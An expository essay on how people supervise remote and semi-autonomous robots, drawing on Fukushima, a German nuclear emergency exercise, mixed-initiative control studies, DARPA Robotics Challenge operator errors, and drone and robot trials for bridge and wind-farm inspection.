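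Supervisors of the tunnel robots met a similar limit. MARBLE's supervisor knew there was more to explore below the stairs but could not get the robot down them. CSIRO's operators could not make a fallen robot stand up again. On the course in Brisbane, people nearby could at least deal with simpler problems, such as when a robot wandered into the staging area and they stopped it, fixed the gap in the course and let it continue. In a collapsed tunnel, there may be nobody close enough to do that.

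## Nuclear emergencies: robots driven by hand and robots that share control

Operators at nuclear accidents have mostly relied on teleoperation, although there seems to be good reason to send robots that can manage alone. Radiation limits how long people can stay near a damaged reactor, so this is another place where nobody may be close enough to free a stuck robot.

### Fukushima Daiichi in 2011

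On 11 March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Japanese engineers had built robots for nuclear emergencies after an accident in 1999, but these could not work when they were needed, as Kawatsuma and colleagues report in *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima-Daiichi accident* (2012). Instead, machines from the United States and Sweden scouted and cleared rubble outside the buildings, and two Japanese robots, Quince and JAEA-3, explored inside.

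Quince's developers added a cable link to the robot and equipment for installing a water gauge in a reactor building's basement. Meanwhile, staff from the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), practised driving it in a laboratory, according to Nagatani and colleagues' *Emergency response to the nuclear accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). Other plant workers in protective suits drove military-grade robots for hours at a time after only brief training, sometimes with their radiation alarms sounding.

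In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) give three reasons why people still drive disaster robots by hand. Damaged buildings are irregular and keep changing. Some of the work needs human judgement, such as deciding whether a victim is alive. And industries where a mistake can be catastrophic are slow to trust autonomous systems. Citing Nagatani and colleagues, Chiou and colleagues attribute the hand driving at Fukushima to this lack of trust, since the robots there had various autonomous functions that went unused.

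The caution had some basis, since a robot that breaks down in a corridor can block the next one. But an operator can't drive a robot by hand once the communication link fails. *Quinceによる福島原発対応 Ver2*, the mission log kept by Quince's developer, fuRo, shows that the first Quince sampled dust, inspected a cooling system and measured radiation on several floors. On 20 October 2011 it photographed the fuel pool on the fifth floor of Unit 2, then lost its communication cable and could not return.

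For the next two robots, the developers built an automatic cable winder, a simpler controller and a screen with warnings. If a cable broke again, a second robot would restore communication so that both could return together. These changes made hand driving more dependable, and the operator still drove the robot back. Teleoperation had moved the driver away from the reactor, but other workers still had to go near it and had been exposed to radiation during both jobs. To reduce their exposure, the developers added carrying handles and made the batteries quicker to change.

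### The KHG exercise

A decade later, the robots of Germany's nuclear emergency service, KHG, still had no autonomous functions. Its operators drive every machine by hand from a truck with filtered air, parked at a safe distance. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* describes how its researchers drove the robots this way as trainees during the five-day exercise in Karlsruhe.

The main robot, Telemax, has flippers for climbing and an arm with six joints. To warm up, the trainees drove it out of a crowded warehouse and into a dimly lit gazebo, where they stacked six small wooden pieces into a slide and rolled a steel ball down it. The second mission simulated an accident. Each trainee drove Telemax to a mock-up room, hooked a wire loop over the door handle and reversed the robot while moving the arm to pull the door open. After driving up a ramp at the sill, the trainee had to find an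 object the size of an AA battery, take the lid off a shielded container, put the object inside and replace the lid. The trainee then had to drive the robot out and use it to close the door.

The mission took about 65 minutes on average. A second operator drove a small camera robot behind Telemax to show it from the outside, as KHG does on every mission, so the job took two operators. Even so, two of the three trainees needed a team member, who was standing near the robot for safety, to talk them through getting it out. In a real accident, radiation could prevent anyone from standing there.

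The researchers concluded that the main loss of performance came from the demands on the operator's attention. Some were perceptual, because the cameras had narrow views and the picture quality varied. Others came from controlling the wheels, flippers and arm by hand. Each kind made the other worse, since the operator had to work out what was happening while driving. Tired trainees also made many unnecessary movements. A better display would reduce the perceptual demands but not the number of joints the operator had to control.

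This evidence comes from the researchers' notes and informal conversations with KHG staff. Nobody measured workload, and there was no autonomous robot for comparison. Experienced KHG operators would presumably have struggled less than the trainees. The exercise still gives a fair picture of what newly trained operators face, and many operators at Fukushima were newly trained. The proposed remedy, variable autonomy, needs separate evidence, particularly because two of the researchers, Manolis Chiou and Rustam Stolkin, had already spent years developing it.

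### How control passes between person and robot

Chiou and Stolkin, with Nick Hawes, built a version of variable autonomy in which a robot has two modes. In teleoperation, the operator steers with a joypad. In autonomy, the operator clicks a point on the map and the robot drives itself there. Under *human-initiative* control, only the operator can switch between the modes, by pressing a button. Under *mixed-initiative* control, the software can switch too, in either direction.

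The software switches when the robot makes poor progress. A route planner works out how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal, using a map that leaves out unexpected obstacles. The software compares this ideal speed with the actual one:

*error = ideal speed − actual speed*

Because a momentary dip in speed means little, the software smooths the error over time:

*smoothed error = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error*

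In the first version, the software switched control when the smoothed error passed 0.07 metres per second, whoever was driving. The largest possible error is 0.1 metres per second, so if a robot that has been moving well suddenly stops, the smoothed error takes 20 updates to reach the threshold. A single bad reading adds at most 0.006 metres per second. The researchers chose these settings by replaying earlier runs and looking for values that matched the moments when people had switched control themselves.

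This version still switched control far too often in a pilot test, so the researchers replaced the fixed threshold with overlapping grades of small, medium and large error. The software now switches control when the error is large, unless the robot is reversing, because the driver is then assumed to be backing out of trouble. The software alerts the operator to each switch with an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen.

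The operator can take control back at once by pressing the button. The software has to wait a couple of seconds after each switch, but can then take over again if progress still looks poor, so neither has the final say. The operator is on the loop while the robot drives itself, and when the operator drives, the software monitors them and can step in, much as the F-16's software does with the pilot.

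### Who should be able to switch?

Chiou and colleagues tested the system first with a simulated robot and then with a real one. In the simulation, 16 people drove the robot across an arena and back. In one area, noise in the robot's laser scanner made its autonomous navigation worse. In another, the operator had to compare pairs of three-dimensional shapes on ten cards, which took attention away from driving.

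The second experiment took place in part of a university building. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier work, drove a wheeled robot through offices to find hazard signs and "victims" (a toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one). They also had to sketch what they found on a floor plan. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, and shiny surfaces interfered with the laser readings.

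| Who could switch control | Simulated robot: average time | Simulated robot: workload score | Real robot: average time | Real robot: workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (teleoperation only) | – | – | 366.3 s | 38.9 |
| The person only | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 327.9 s | 25.9 |
| The software only | 392.3 s | 28.9 | – | – |
| Either | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 349.5 s | 29.9 |

In the simulation, people finished 44 seconds sooner when the software could switch as well, and rated the work as easier. However, the same people had done the human-initiative runs seven months earlier, so they had already practised when they tried the new system. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run, and none for four of the participants, so its switches can hardly explain the whole improvement.

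Reassurance may explain some of it. One participant said that if they neglected the robot completely, "at least it will do something meaningful". That freed people to concentrate on the cards, which they finished about as quickly as they did without a robot to drive.

The trial with the real robot was a fairer comparison because each person used all three forms of control and the order varied. Letting the operator switch saved 38 seconds, or about 10%, compared with teleoperation alone. This was the only statistically significant difference in completion time. The time for mixed-initiative control fell between the two.

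The researchers think a "conflict for control" held the system back. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and others edged slowly around the box. The software detected poor progress towards the original goal and switched to autonomy, and the operators then took control back. Operators made about 11.7 switches per run themselves, compared with 9.1 when the software could not interfere. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer, although it may have switched more often for people who were already struggling. Several participants found the software's switching intrusive, and others thought it redundant because pressing the button was easy enough.

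In these disputes, the operator knew that the goal had changed, but the software had not detected the change. Chiou and colleagues suggest software that predicts what the operator is trying to do, explains why it would switch control and negotiates before doing so. They also argue that the robot should keep some power to take over in case the operator is incapacitated or the link fails. Neither experiment tested this, but it would have been useful in October 2011, when a Quince robot lost its cable and could not drive itself back.

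For now, the evidence better supports letting the operator decide when to hand over the driving. That evidence comes from a dozen volunteers, mostly young men from a computer science department, and the robot drove on flat office floors. It also covers only driving, while the KHG trainees had much of their trouble with the arm.

### Operator errors at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

Fukushima also prompted DARPA to run a competition for robots that could work in damaged buildings. At the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in 2015, 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, the organisers degraded communications for much of the run to imitate a disaster.

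Most teams divided the work between operator and robot in a similar way. A remote operator marked the valve or door handle in the robot's camera images or laser scans. The software then planned the movement and kept the robot balanced, and the operator could correct a footstep before the robot took it. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations of what had gone wrong and reported that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous.

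Each of the top six teams reported a major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task, or a reset or long delay. Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem, but came to see operator errors as the biggest threat to the robots' stability and performance. They also credit operators with the robots' good performance, since people did much of the perceiving and deciding that the software could not do.

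Team IHMC, the runner-up, finished all eight tasks in just over 50 minutes on its better run, but its robot fell twice during the finals, once because of operator error and once because of a software fault, according to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017). Another team's operator triggered the wrong motion. The team's paper, *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), reports that the interface had no protection against dangerous commands. Later in the same run, the robot became entangled in debris because the crew did not understand the robot's surroundings well enough, and its motors overheated while they tried to free it.

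The teams' reports show that skilled people made serious errors, but they do not give an error rate. Atkeson and colleagues counted how many leading teams had such errors, not how many errors occurred or how many commands went well. The reports were voluntary, and teams may differ in what they call an operator error. Time pressure probably contributed to the errors, although a real emergency would bring its own pressure. No team ran the same course with less human involvement, so the finals cannot show whether more autonomy would have reduced total failures.

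Some teams found ways to limit the damage. Atkeson's own team, WPI-CMU, wrote software that detected when the robot was starting to push itself off balance and froze it. This gave the distant operator enough time to work out what to do and step in, and it prevented several falls during practice and at the finals. Team IHMC added a second person, who kept checklists and spoke up when the main operator was about to make a mistake. Its data suggested that this could prevent many failures, though it required another operator. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) likewise associated better performance with a balance between the operator's abilities and the robot's.

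Losing contact with a robot caused trouble even when the operators had done nothing wrong. WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in an area that was supposed to have full communications. The robot was standing in front of the stairs, so the team lost only time. Carnegie Mellon's robot CHIMP lost contact while driving and crashed the car. It could easily have stopped the car by itself if its team had programmed a safe stop for lost contact.

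Many robots also needed people to pick them up or free them. Atkeson and colleagues judged that, among the teams that attempted every task, only CHIMP and their own robot would have survived both days without such help. On its first run, for example, CHIMP caught a limb on the car while getting out, and the operators may not have realised it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DRC Finals CMU CHIMP gets up after fall*. The robot toppled back into the car, paused, moved its limbs clear and got out.

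Humanoid robots have since become much less dependent on step-by-step commands. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes this change at IHMC, whose operators closely directed its 2015 robot through each task. Its new robot, Alex, goes through doors automatically in tens of seconds with little attention from its operator. This automation removes many of the small commands an operator could get wrong, but it does not determine which doors are safe to open.

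### The pipes at Fukushima in 2024

People caused the next failure at Fukushima while preparing the equipment, so more autonomy would not have prevented it. In August 2024, TEPCO was about to take its first sample of melted fuel from Unit 2, using a telescopic arm with a gripper that operators would control from a remote operations room. To get the arm into the reactor's containment vessel, workers beside the reactor had to connect five 1.5-metre pipes by hand while a motor fed them in one after another. TEPCO's *Status of the Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation and Fuel Debris Trial* (2024) describes this mix of manual and remote work.

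On the morning of 22 August, a final check at the site found the pipes in the wrong order, with pipe 1 fourth instead of first. TEPCO halted the work before the device had passed the valve that seals off the vessel. In *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension of Unit 2 PCV Fuel Debris Trial* (2024), TEPCO traced the mistake to late July.

| Date | What happened on site | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
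| 27 July | Workers carried in four pipes, left pipe 1 behind as they neared their radiation limit for the day, and reported that all five were in place | The main contractor's manager accepted the report and stayed out because of the radiation |
| 28 July | Workers threaded a cable through pipes 2 to 5 | The manager visited, noticed that a pipe was missing and found it, but did not read its number |
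| 28–29 July | Workers put pipe 1 between pipes 4 and 5, on the manager's instructions, and threaded the cable through it | The manager did not check the order. TEPCO confirmed that the cable was in, but not the order |
| 22 August | Workers prepared to connect the first pipe | The final check on site found the error |

The stray pipe was number 1, but the manager thought it was number 2. Pipes 2, 3 and 4 share a design, so putting the stray pipe after the others seemed harmless and would spare the workers some radiation. Pipe 1 looks the same from outside but lacks the screw holes for a part that workers attach to the other pipes.

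In its account, TEPCO says that the contractor's workers and manager were on site in July, but not whether any TEPCO staff were there or who noticed the error in August. Fox News reported that workers noticed it but could not correct it within the time their radiation limit allowed. According to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media Criticizes Tokyo Electric Power's Nuclear Plant Management Failure*, Japanese media reported that neither TEPCO nor the main contractor had checked the site between installation and the start of the work. This report is second-hand but consistent with TEPCO's chronology.

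The pipes lay in the wrong order for more than three weeks, so a supervisor in the remote operations room would have had plenty of time to act. But operators there could not see the numbers on the pipes. If the work had needed their approval, they would have seen five pipes with a cable running through them, exactly as in training, and could reasonably have approved it.

The necessary information was on site, but people there missed it too. The markings were hard to read through full protective gear, and radiation gave everyone a reason to leave quickly. In training, the pipes had always been in the right order, so nobody had practised checking them. Each person further from the reactor then relied on what someone closer had reported or on what had happened in training. To get the information, someone on site needed the task of reading five numbers and enough time to do it.

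TEPCO said the main cause was that it had not checked the transport of the pipes and the threading of the cable itself, because it treated them as general preparation. It promised to check such work itself, put extra markings on the pipes, write their order into the procedure and have people with experience of difficult field work review every step. Direct checks expose more people to radiation, so markings that a remote camera can read would be preferable wherever they are enough.

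TEPCO announced in *Commencement of the Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024) that work had resumed on 10 September, 19 days after the halt. A week later, pictures from two cameras at the end of the arm stopped reaching the remote operations room properly, according to TEPCO's *The status of Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024). This time the operators saw the fault on their own monitors before trying to grip any fuel. *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (2025), from Japan's industry ministry, METI, records that TEPCO started again on 28 October and that the device retrieved its first sample on 7 November and another the following April.

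## Inspecting wind farms, industrial plants and bridges from a distance

At Fukushima, nobody was assigned to read the numbers on five pipes, but on bridges, wind turbines and industrial plants, inspection is a job in its own right. Owners increasingly send robots to places that inspectors used to reach by rope, boat or lift. The robot usually changes nothing on site. It brings back pictures or readings, and a person uses them to decide whether the structure is sound. An inspection can fail because the robot gets stuck or damages itself. It can also fail when the robot works perfectly, if nobody notices a crack that is clearly visible in the pictures.

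### Who decides at each step

An inspection involves choosing a route, moving along it, taking images or readings, judging whether they show a defect, and ordering a repair. The table compares how these steps are divided between people and robots in two cases. One is a ground robot for offshore wind farms from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, which Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues describe in *Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics* (2021). The other is the camera drone as American bridge inspectors typically use it.

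| Step | Heriot-Watt's ground robot | Drone at a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the route | The operator places waypoints on a map | The pilot and the inspector |
| Moving | The robot drives, and the operator can stop it | The pilot flies, and software steadies the drone |
| Taking images or readings | The robot, at the planned waypoints | The inspector or a camera operator |
| Judging a defect | Software marks suspect areas and a person interprets them | The inspector, live or later on a screen |
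| Ordering a repair | The wind farm's operator | The bridge's owner |

A person is on the loop while the Heriot-Watt robot drives and takes readings. That person or a colleague is in the loop for repairs, because work on a turbine blade starts only when someone orders it. The bridge drone needs far more attention. One of the two models that researchers flew for the National Academies' *Uncrewed Aerial Systems Applications for Bridge Inspections* (2024) had separate controls for a pilot and a camera operator, so its fan-out was half a robot per person.

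Monitoring a drone's movement and judging defects call for different skills, and they leave very different amounts of time to correct an error. A pilot has a second or two to stop a drone drifting into a girder, whereas there may be years to catch a missed crack. Idaho normally has to inspect its bridges every 24 months, according to Dorafshan, Maguire and colleagues' *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Augmented Bridge Inspection Feasibility Study* (2017), so a crack that one inspector overlooks can keep growing until the next visit. Nothing prompts anyone to look again before then, because a missed crack looks the same in the records as a sound weld. Requiring a person to approve every reported defect filters out false alarms but doesn't find the defects that were missed.

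### The Heriot-Watt system for offshore wind

Offshore wind operators have a strong reason to want robots that work alone. According to Mitchell and colleagues, getting engineers to the site accounts for about 80% of operating and maintenance costs. They envisaged a robot permanently based on an offshore platform and supervised by an operator on shore. Their 2021 survey of the field found no robot based offshore in this way, and most of the robots in use needed people nearby to support them.

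Their system maintains a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the site, the robot and the structure that it updates as they change. To make the site model, an operator first drives the robot around by hand while its laser scanners map the area. During the mission, the robot compares this map with live scans and marks each square of a grid as clear or occupied, so it can steer around new obstacles.

The model of the robot lists its critical parts and the states each can be in, such as "working", "high temperature" or "degrading". It also records whether a fault in one part "must", "might" or "could" cause a fault in another. This is meant to let the software infer a possible fault in a part that has no sensor, such as a wheel. The model of the structure changes when the robot's radar takes a reading. On a turbine blade, for example, the operator sees healthy areas in green and defective ones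 in red hatching, and can click on a defect for a diagnosis or the detailed radar signal.

The robot handles its own faults with two thresholds. If a motor passes the lower temperature threshold, the software warns the operator and asks whether to stop, but the robot keeps driving unless the operator says yes. If the motor passes the upper threshold, the robot stops by itself and notifies the operator. Battery charge, memory use and processor use have similar pairs of thresholds. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the warning is close to step six, where the person has a veto, and the automatic stop is at step seven, where the machine acts and always reports.

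An operator who wants to continue therefore cannot override the upper threshold during the mission, although an experienced operator can change the thresholds while planning it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen thresholds could put the mission ahead of the robot's condition.

During the mission, the operator sees the robot's status on screen, with any faulty part of its body coloured red. To move the two arms, the operator sets a movement with sliders and watches a translucent "ghost" of the arms perform it on screen before sending the command to the real arms. The operator is therefore in the loop for the arms and on the loop for the driving, which is a sensible division if the arms are one day to turn valves and switches, as the designers intend.

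### A trial in a confined space

The researchers tested the system at an onshore training site laid out like an offshore substation, with dense piping and gaps barely wider than the robot. Radio conditions were difficult, so they installed a base station and fitted the robot with high-gain transceivers. The robot drove to two places and inspected each with its radar. As it headed back to its starting point, extra code simulated three faults.

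The first was a motor heating up, and the second was software using too much memory or processing power. Both times, the robot warned the operator and carried on. The third was a low battery, and the robot stopped and waited for someone to recover it.

The robot had behaved as designed, and stopping was a reasonable response to a failing battery. Offshore, though, somebody would have to go out and fetch it after a safe stop like this, and the reason for using a robot was to avoid the cost of sending people out. The robot is also designed to retreat to an accessible recovery zone when a failure is coming, which would at least shorten the search.

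All three faults involved things the robot measures about itself, and the researchers had written the rules for detecting them. The site was sheltered from the weather. The results also cover only the robot's reactions, so they do not show whether an operator on shore would notice a warning in the middle of the night and judge it correctly.

The trial also did not establish how well the system finds defects. The radar clearly distinguished lightly corroded steel from clean, polished steel from 10 centimetres away, and in a related test it detected damage inside a retired turbine blade. In both cases the researchers knew what was in front of the sensor. A robot can correctly report that it has no faults of its own and still miss a crack in the structure it is inspecting. Measuring how often that happens requires a trial in which someone hides the defects from the inspectors.

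### What inspectors find by hand

*Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (2019), by Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, describes a trial at Purdue University in Indiana. Researchers hung painted pieces of steel girder and plate from a frame, about 7.6 metres above the ground, to imitate the underside of a highway bridge. A wooden deck shaded the steel, and wooden braces got in the way as real ones would. Thirty working inspectors examined the pieces at close range from a lift. Most of the pieces had no cracks, and the rest contained 70 cracks between 1.3 and 13.7 centimetres long.

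On average, the inspectors found 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65%, in just over four hours. The best found 60 and the worst 22. They also reported an average of 90 cracks that did not exist, ranging from 14 to 268 per inspector. By these averages, only about one in three reported cracks was real. The chance of finding a crack was 50% at a length of 2.5 centimetres and reached 90% at about 14 centimetres.

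Detection fell very slightly with each year of experience in the job, and no single factor, such as training, weather or time spent, explained much of the difference between people.

Sending a second inspector would help less than one would expect from the averages, because some cracks are hard to see and inspectors tend to miss the same ones. All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, the longest of which was more than 8 centimetres. If each inspector had missed 35% of the cracks at random, two inspectors would both have missed about 12%, and 30 would almost certainly have found every crack between them.

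Inspectors found a much smaller share of the cracks in other conditions. The first 11 inspectors also examined the frame from the ground, some with binoculars, and found 4% of the cracks, although the girders' bottom flanges hid some of them completely. The same 11 found 11% of the cracks in weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust. They would probably find more on a real bridge, where traffic keeps working cracks open. The test frame didn't move, so rust slowly covered its cracks.

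Remote inspection is usually compared with inspection at arm's length. In these results, arm's-length inspectors miss about a third of the cracks and raise two false alarms for every real one, so a remote inspection can match them without finding every crack.

### The same frame through a drone's camera

Dorafshan and colleagues had four bridge inspectors examine parts of the Purdue frame with a small drone, the DJI Mavic. Each had 20 minutes on another structure to get used to the camera controls. The inspectors found 50%, 58%, 48% and 60% of the cracks in the parts they covered.

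Those rates cannot be compared directly with the 65% from the hands-on trial, because the four drone inspectors covered different parts of the frame. The table groups their results by type of steel and weights the hands-on averages to the same mix of cracks. It counts a crack once for each drone inspector who had the chance to find it.

| Part of the frame | Found with the drone | Drone rate | Hands-on rate |
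|---|---|---|---|
| Girders | 47 of 78 | 60% | 60% |
| Welded cover plates | 6 of 24 | 25% | 62% |
| Riveted plates | 11 of 18 | 61% | 84% |
| All | 64 of 120 | 53% | 64% |

The drone inspectors did as well as people on the lift when checking the girders but much worse on the plates, and two of the four found none of the cracks in the welded plates. Dorafshan and colleagues suggest that the riveted plates favoured hands-on inspectors because they were easy to reach, half from the ground and the rest from a ladder. If so, drones compare best with hands-on inspection in awkward places, where a person on a lift also struggles to get a good view.

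False calls were common with both methods. For three of the drone inspectors, 13% to 27% of the reported cracks were real, and for the fourth, 46% were. The hands-on averages for the girders ranged from 29% to 36%. The four drone inspectors also took longer on the first row of girders, averaging about an hour compared with 45 minutes for the hands-on group.

Only four inspectors used drones, so one unusual person can shift the results substantially. All four had overall rates well inside the 31% to 86% range for hands-on inspection, so who inspects may matter more than whether they use a drone. Campbell, in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, also found large differences between inspectors whichever method they used.

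Reviewing the drone's pictures on a larger screen had mixed results. In an earlier test on the frame, one inspector watched the girders live through the drone's camera and later reviewed 990 still pictures on a 27-inch monitor. The review cut the number of reported cracks by at least half, because many turned out to be scratches, rust or notches in the weld, while the detection rate fell only from 64% to 61%. But on the welded plates, the review caught none of the cracks, compared with 75% in the live view. Flying and reviewing also took nearly six hours for the girders, about two and a half times the average for hands-on inspection.

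The drone did worse on a real bridge. At Ashton, Idaho, earlier inspectors had found fatigue cracks in the steel and drawn lines around them. The drone's pictures showed the lines but not the cracks. Indoors, the same model had photographed a known crack from 20 to 25 centimetres away, but in gusty wind under the bridge the pilot could not safely bring it closer than about 75 centimetres. Over the river the drone could not hold its position, because it steadied itself by bouncing sound off the ground, and the fast water disrupted the signal.

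In *Benchmarking Unmanned Aerial Systems-Assisted Inspection of Steel Bridges for Fatigue Cracks*, Dorafshan, Campbell and colleagues (2021) sent the four inspectors' videos to 19 people who had never been near the frame, for review at a desk. The researchers concluded that drone-assisted and hands-on inspections detected cracks at comparable rates but that the hands-on ones were more accurate. In the 2017 figures, the detection rates were closer for the girders than for the plates.

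These trials used drones that are now old. Newer cameras and steadier flight would probably narrow the gap, but it is hard to say by how much. Connor and Capa Salinas, in *Development of an Integrated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Validation Center* (2025), found that there were still no standard tests of what an inspection drone can detect, so bridge owners had to rely on vendors' promotional claims. They proposed a set of tests, including one in a chamber shaped like parts of a bridge and another in a chamber with changing wind. For wind turbines and process plants, no published trial seems to have compared remote and hands-on inspectors on the same hidden defects.

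### What a picture leaves out

An inspector at the girder can test it by hand as well as look at it. Campbell and colleagues recommend that every inspector carry a flashlight, wire brush, scraper, hammer, magnifying glasses and mirror. Scraping can show whether a dark line is a crack or a scratch in the paint, and a loose rivet or hollow patch of concrete sounds different when struck with a hammer. The researchers in the Purdue trial could not determine how much such tools help, because inspectors brought different ones and the researchers collected too little information about their use. The flashlight may be an exception, since inspectors used one for 20 of their 21 finds on weathering steel.

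An inspector on site can lean sideways to get a second angle, but a remote inspector has to ask for one while the drone is still in place, and sometimes the drone can't provide it. Researchers working for the National Academies found that when their smaller drone flew between closely spaced girders, it drifted close enough to the steel to make the pilot uncomfortable. Their larger drone had a better camera but rarely fitted above the girders' bottom flanges.

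In the National Academies study, three inspectors who had not been at the bridge also reviewed some of the video. The pictures were good enough for writing a report, but they did not show every side of each part. One reviewer spotted a bent cross frame and a poor weld that deserved a closer look. An inspector on site could have checked them within minutes, but the reviewer would have needed a second trip. The study therefore advises against replacing on-site inspectors with remote reviewers. It suggests that the inspector review the pictures on a large screen while still at the bridge, which keeps most of the benefit of the drone and lets the inspector check anything doubtful by hand.

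Images also show little of a structure's history. At Ashton, earlier inspectors had recorded some of what they knew in pen on the steel, and without those marks a remote inspector would have had no reason to look twice at those spots. A maintenance worker may know that a certain weld is a repair, or that a stain has been there for ten years, but a remote reviewer could learn this only if someone had recorded it and linked it to the right part of the picture.

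Smell and background noise are harder to record. In a chemical plant, a worker may smell leaking gas or hear a failing bearing on the way to read a gauge. A robot can carry a gas detector or a microphone, but its designers must decide beforehand what it should sense. The comparisons at Purdue cannot show how much these chance observations matter, because they involved fatigue cracks, which inspectors don't find by smell or background noise.

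Practising inspectors have noticed some of these losses. In a survey in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) for Bridge Inspection Safety*, one complained of "not being able to adequately see and feel the area being inspected". Another had strong reservations about using drones on steel members whose failure could bring down a bridge. A third, however, thought drones were worth using for safety and savings.

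Automatic defect-detection software works from the same pictures, so it lacks the same information. Its performance also depends on its training data. One company in the National Academies study had trained its model mainly on cracks in asphalt-type road surfaces, and the model was ineffective on prestressed concrete.

### Access, records and safety

Robots have advantages that a comparison of hit rates leaves out. People often inspect bridges from the ground because a lift is expensive and may require closing a lane. The Purdue inspectors found almost no cracks from the ground, so even a mediocre view from a drone could well be an improvement. Some robots also carry instruments that detect what people cannot see, such as the Heriot-Watt radar, which scans the inside of a blade from its outer surface.

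Drones are even better at finding defects that are out in the open. Iowa State University's *Use of Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Hairline Crack Detection* (2025) found that low-altitude photographs were useful for spotting hairline cracks in bridge decks. Decks are flat, well lit and easy to fly over, unlike shaded welds between girders.

Estimates of how much time drones save vary widely. *UAV-Based Infrastructure Inspections* (2026), a review of the research, reports that drone inspections often take 10–20% as long as traditional ones and can cut costs by up to 40–60%.

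The drone inspections at Purdue took longer than the hands-on ones. Whether a drone saves time depends largely on what it replaces. The National Academies study found that using a drone in place of some rope work on bridge cables saved five days on one bridge and four on another. But where an inspector would have walked underneath with binoculars, setting up the drone and reviewing its video could take longer than the entire traditional inspection.

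Drones can make inspections safer even when they don make them faster. In one of three case studies from the Federal Highway Administration, the drone added no significant financial value but reduced the risk to the inspection team. In a recent field test in Buffalo, New York, drones increased efficiency by 40% and required fewer people, vehicles and lane closures, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026). The same work projects that using drones across the state would cut highway workers' hours in hazardous conditions by about 60%. That projection is much less certain than the Buffalo result because it extrapolates from a prototype.

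A drone can also photograph the same places on every visit. Connor and Capa Salinas point out that later inspectors can compare the current condition with these records and find overlooked defects. Nothing alerts an inspector who misses a crack, and comparing pictures partly makes up for this because a line that has grown between two pictures is easier to recognise than a line in one. The comparison works only if the earlier picture was sharp enough to show the line.

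### When a remote inspection counts

American rules still require hands-on inspection, within arm's length, of steel members in tension whose failure could bring down part or all of a bridge. A drone can help inspectors decide where to look, but someone still has to get that close. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers has completed a project on drones that can manoeuvre around steel bridge members, but the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evaluating the Use of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems for Inspection* lists the resulting guidelines as pending.

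Ship classification societies, which certify that ships meet technical standards, have gone further in accepting robots. In a close-up survey, a surveyor is normally within reach of the steel. The common rules of the International Association of Classification Societies allow a drone or crawler to take the surveyor's place if it provides the same information. The society must agree to the plan beforehand, and the steel must be clean and visible enough for a meaningful examination. If an outside firm operates the robot, the society must have approved that firm, and one of the society's own surveyors must attend. If the images show damage that needs attention, the surveyor can insist on examining it in the traditional way.

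## Rescue sites and storm damage: what people on the ground know

A ship surveyor who doubts a picture can insist on inspecting the steel in person. In a collapsed building that check may be too dangerous, and after a hurricane there may be thousands of houses to visit. Remote supervisors therefore depend heavily on what people at the scene can tell them.

People at a rescue site may know things that a robot arriving later would not record by photographing the rubble. A caretaker may know which stairwell people were using when the building came down. A firefighter returning in the morning may notice that a wall has moved overnight. Rescuers may also have heard from a neighbour about knocking in the basement.

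### From the scene to the robot

A detail on the ground affects a robot's decision only if someone notices it and tells someone else, the message reaches the robot's operator, the operator can enter it through the interface, and the robot can use it.

Suppose a neighbour tells a firefighter that a man usually slept in the back room of the basement. If the firefighter goes off shift without passing this on, the robot may search the front rooms instead. If the message reaches the operator but the map accepts only waypoints, the operator can send the robot to the back room but cannot record why, and the next operator may cancel the trip. If the robot cannot get down the stairs, the information will not help it.

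A chain like this can be weak even when each link is fairly strong. If each link holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chance that the information gets through is:

*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59*

Real links are not independent, because a hectic night weakens several at once. Still, a better interface may disappoint, because by this calculation making that one link perfect would raise the chance only to about 66%.

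Putting a human in the loop delays the decision while news arrives, but it doesn't repair the chain. With a human on the loop, the news has to arrive before the robot acts or within the intervention window. Neither arrangement helps if the first link fails, as it did with the misplaced pipe at Fukushima. The second link can fail because people don't know whom to tell, which is a problem for firefighters blocked by a stalled robotaxi.

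### The World Trade Center, 2001

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue followed the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. Robin Murphy, a roboticist then at the University of South Florida, led one of the four robot teams there and describes the first ten days in *Trial by Fire* (2004).

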